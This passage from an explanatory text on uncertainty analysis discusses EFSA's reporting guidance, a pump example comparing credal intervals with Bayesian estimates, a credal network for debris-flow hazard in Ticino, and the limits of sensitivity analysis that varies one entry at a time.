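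The companion *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) is more flexible in practice. Assessors can quantify uncertainty fully, with probabilities and distributions, or partially, with probability bounds, and can start with the simple option and refine only what matters. These documents still appear to be current, since the latest item on EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* page is an August 2023 tutorial on using its guidance. According to the tutorial's page *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, assessors can report probabilities, distributions, bounds or ranges from a standard scale. If they use words from the scale, EFSA tells them always to give the numerical range too.

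An analyst could therefore report the pump's credal interval, but would have to explain possibility degrees at length. The report would also need to list separately what the interval leaves out, such as gritty water that might affect field pumps but not the test rig. EFSA treats any quantified result as conditional on the assumptions about such factors.

Under EFSA's guidance, assessors characterise the uncertainty and decision-makers decide what to do about it. An analyst who reports only "shut down" on the worst-case rule has made the manager's decision, while one who reports that both options remain has left it to the manager. EFSA also asks assessors who use cautious assumptions to quantify how much protection those assumptions give. For the pump, the credal upper limit on the leak rate is 0.345, which is the highest estimate that a family of priors produces. The true rate can be higher,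 and the second-order network gives a probability of about 0.1 that it is.

### Debris flows in Ticino

Debris flows cause an average of 321 million Swiss francs of damage a year in Switzerland (van Zadelhoff, Bühler and Bründl, 2026, *National-scale debris-flow hazard indication modelling for Swiss railway infrastructure*). Antonucci's credal network, built with the hazard expert Andrea Salvetti, predicts how thick a layer of debris a storm could set moving at a given point in a stream bed. It has 23 variables, including slope, land use, rainfall and grain size. Some of the probability intervals came from a national soil database, through the imprecise Dirichlet model, and others came from Salvetti. The remaining probability tables were determined by physical formulas and contain only zeros and ones.

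The first test used six places in the canton of Ticino where debris flows had occurred. Given the conditions at each place and the heaviest rain to expect in ten years, the network gave the highest class, more than 50 centimetres of moving debris, these probabilities:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.941 | 0.639 to 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.416 | 0.774 | 0.982 |

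Only case 2 produced a visible interval. Antonucci attributes this to informative observations and to the fixed formulas that much of the process follows. For case 6, Antonucci allowed for doubt about the grain size by treating three of its five classes as possible. The probability then ranged from 0.949 to 0.988, which would not change any reasonable decision.

The second application covered the basin of the Acquarossa Creek, where eight debris flows had occurred in 150 years. The network assessed 6,005 points for rainfall with return periods of 10, 30 and 100 years. It placed the most likely starting points along the main channel, consistent with the historical record, and the dangerous area spread upstream as the rain got heavier.

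This is a good use of a credal network because the network combines a database, an expert and physical theory without forcing each into exact probabilities. The evidence that it works is weaker, because all six test sites had suffered a debris flow, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and the expert who approved the results had helped to build the network. The formulas also add false precision. They follow one theory of how debris flows start, and the network gives that theory a probability of 1, although Antonucci cites a more recent rival. *A Framework for Probabilistic Multi-Hazard Assessment of Rain-Triggered Lahars* applies the Bayesian approach to a similar hazard, flows of water and volcanic debris.

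### Is a Bayesian network with sensitivity analysis enough?

The narrow intervals in Ticino support a common objection to all the alternatives to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network with each entry set to the midpoint of its interval would have given much the same answers, with better software, forecasts that anyone can score, and a clear recommendation every time. If the analyst doubts an entry, sensitivity analysis shows whether it matters. The analyst can express caution about leaks through the losses instead of the probabilities. An operator who thinks the true loss from a leak is 140 has an expected loss of 30.8 from continuing to run, and shuts down without needing a worst-case rule.

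Sensitivity analysis that varies one entry at a time can mislead, as the pump example shows. With the other entries at their Bayesian estimates, the loss from keeping the pump running exceeds 30 only if the fault rate is above 0.33 or the leak rate of sound pumps is above 0.2. Both thresholds lie outside the credal intervals, and no leak rate for faulty pumps would be high enough, so an analyst would call the decision safe. But if the fault rate and the leak rate of sound pumps are both at their upper limits, 0.3 and 0.15, the loss is 31.5. A credal network finds such combinations automatically because it in effect varies all the entries at once.

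A Bayesian can reply that such combinations are improbable and that the second-order network already weighs them. The reply is convincing for this pump, because the raw proportions and both common priors favour continuing to run it, and even perfect knowledge of the leak rate would save little. It is weaker when experts' verbal judgements replace the counts, because the second-order distributions are then guesses too, as is any value of further evidence calculated from them. An interval that leaves both options open then represents the evidence more honestly than a narrow preference for one of them.

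Neither method protects against a missing arrow if the analyst varies only the numbers in the tables. For the 700 patients, adding gender to the graph changed the treatment's estimated average effect from benefit to harm. An analyst who suspects a missing arrow has to compare different graphs, or add the hidden cause and accept wider bounds.
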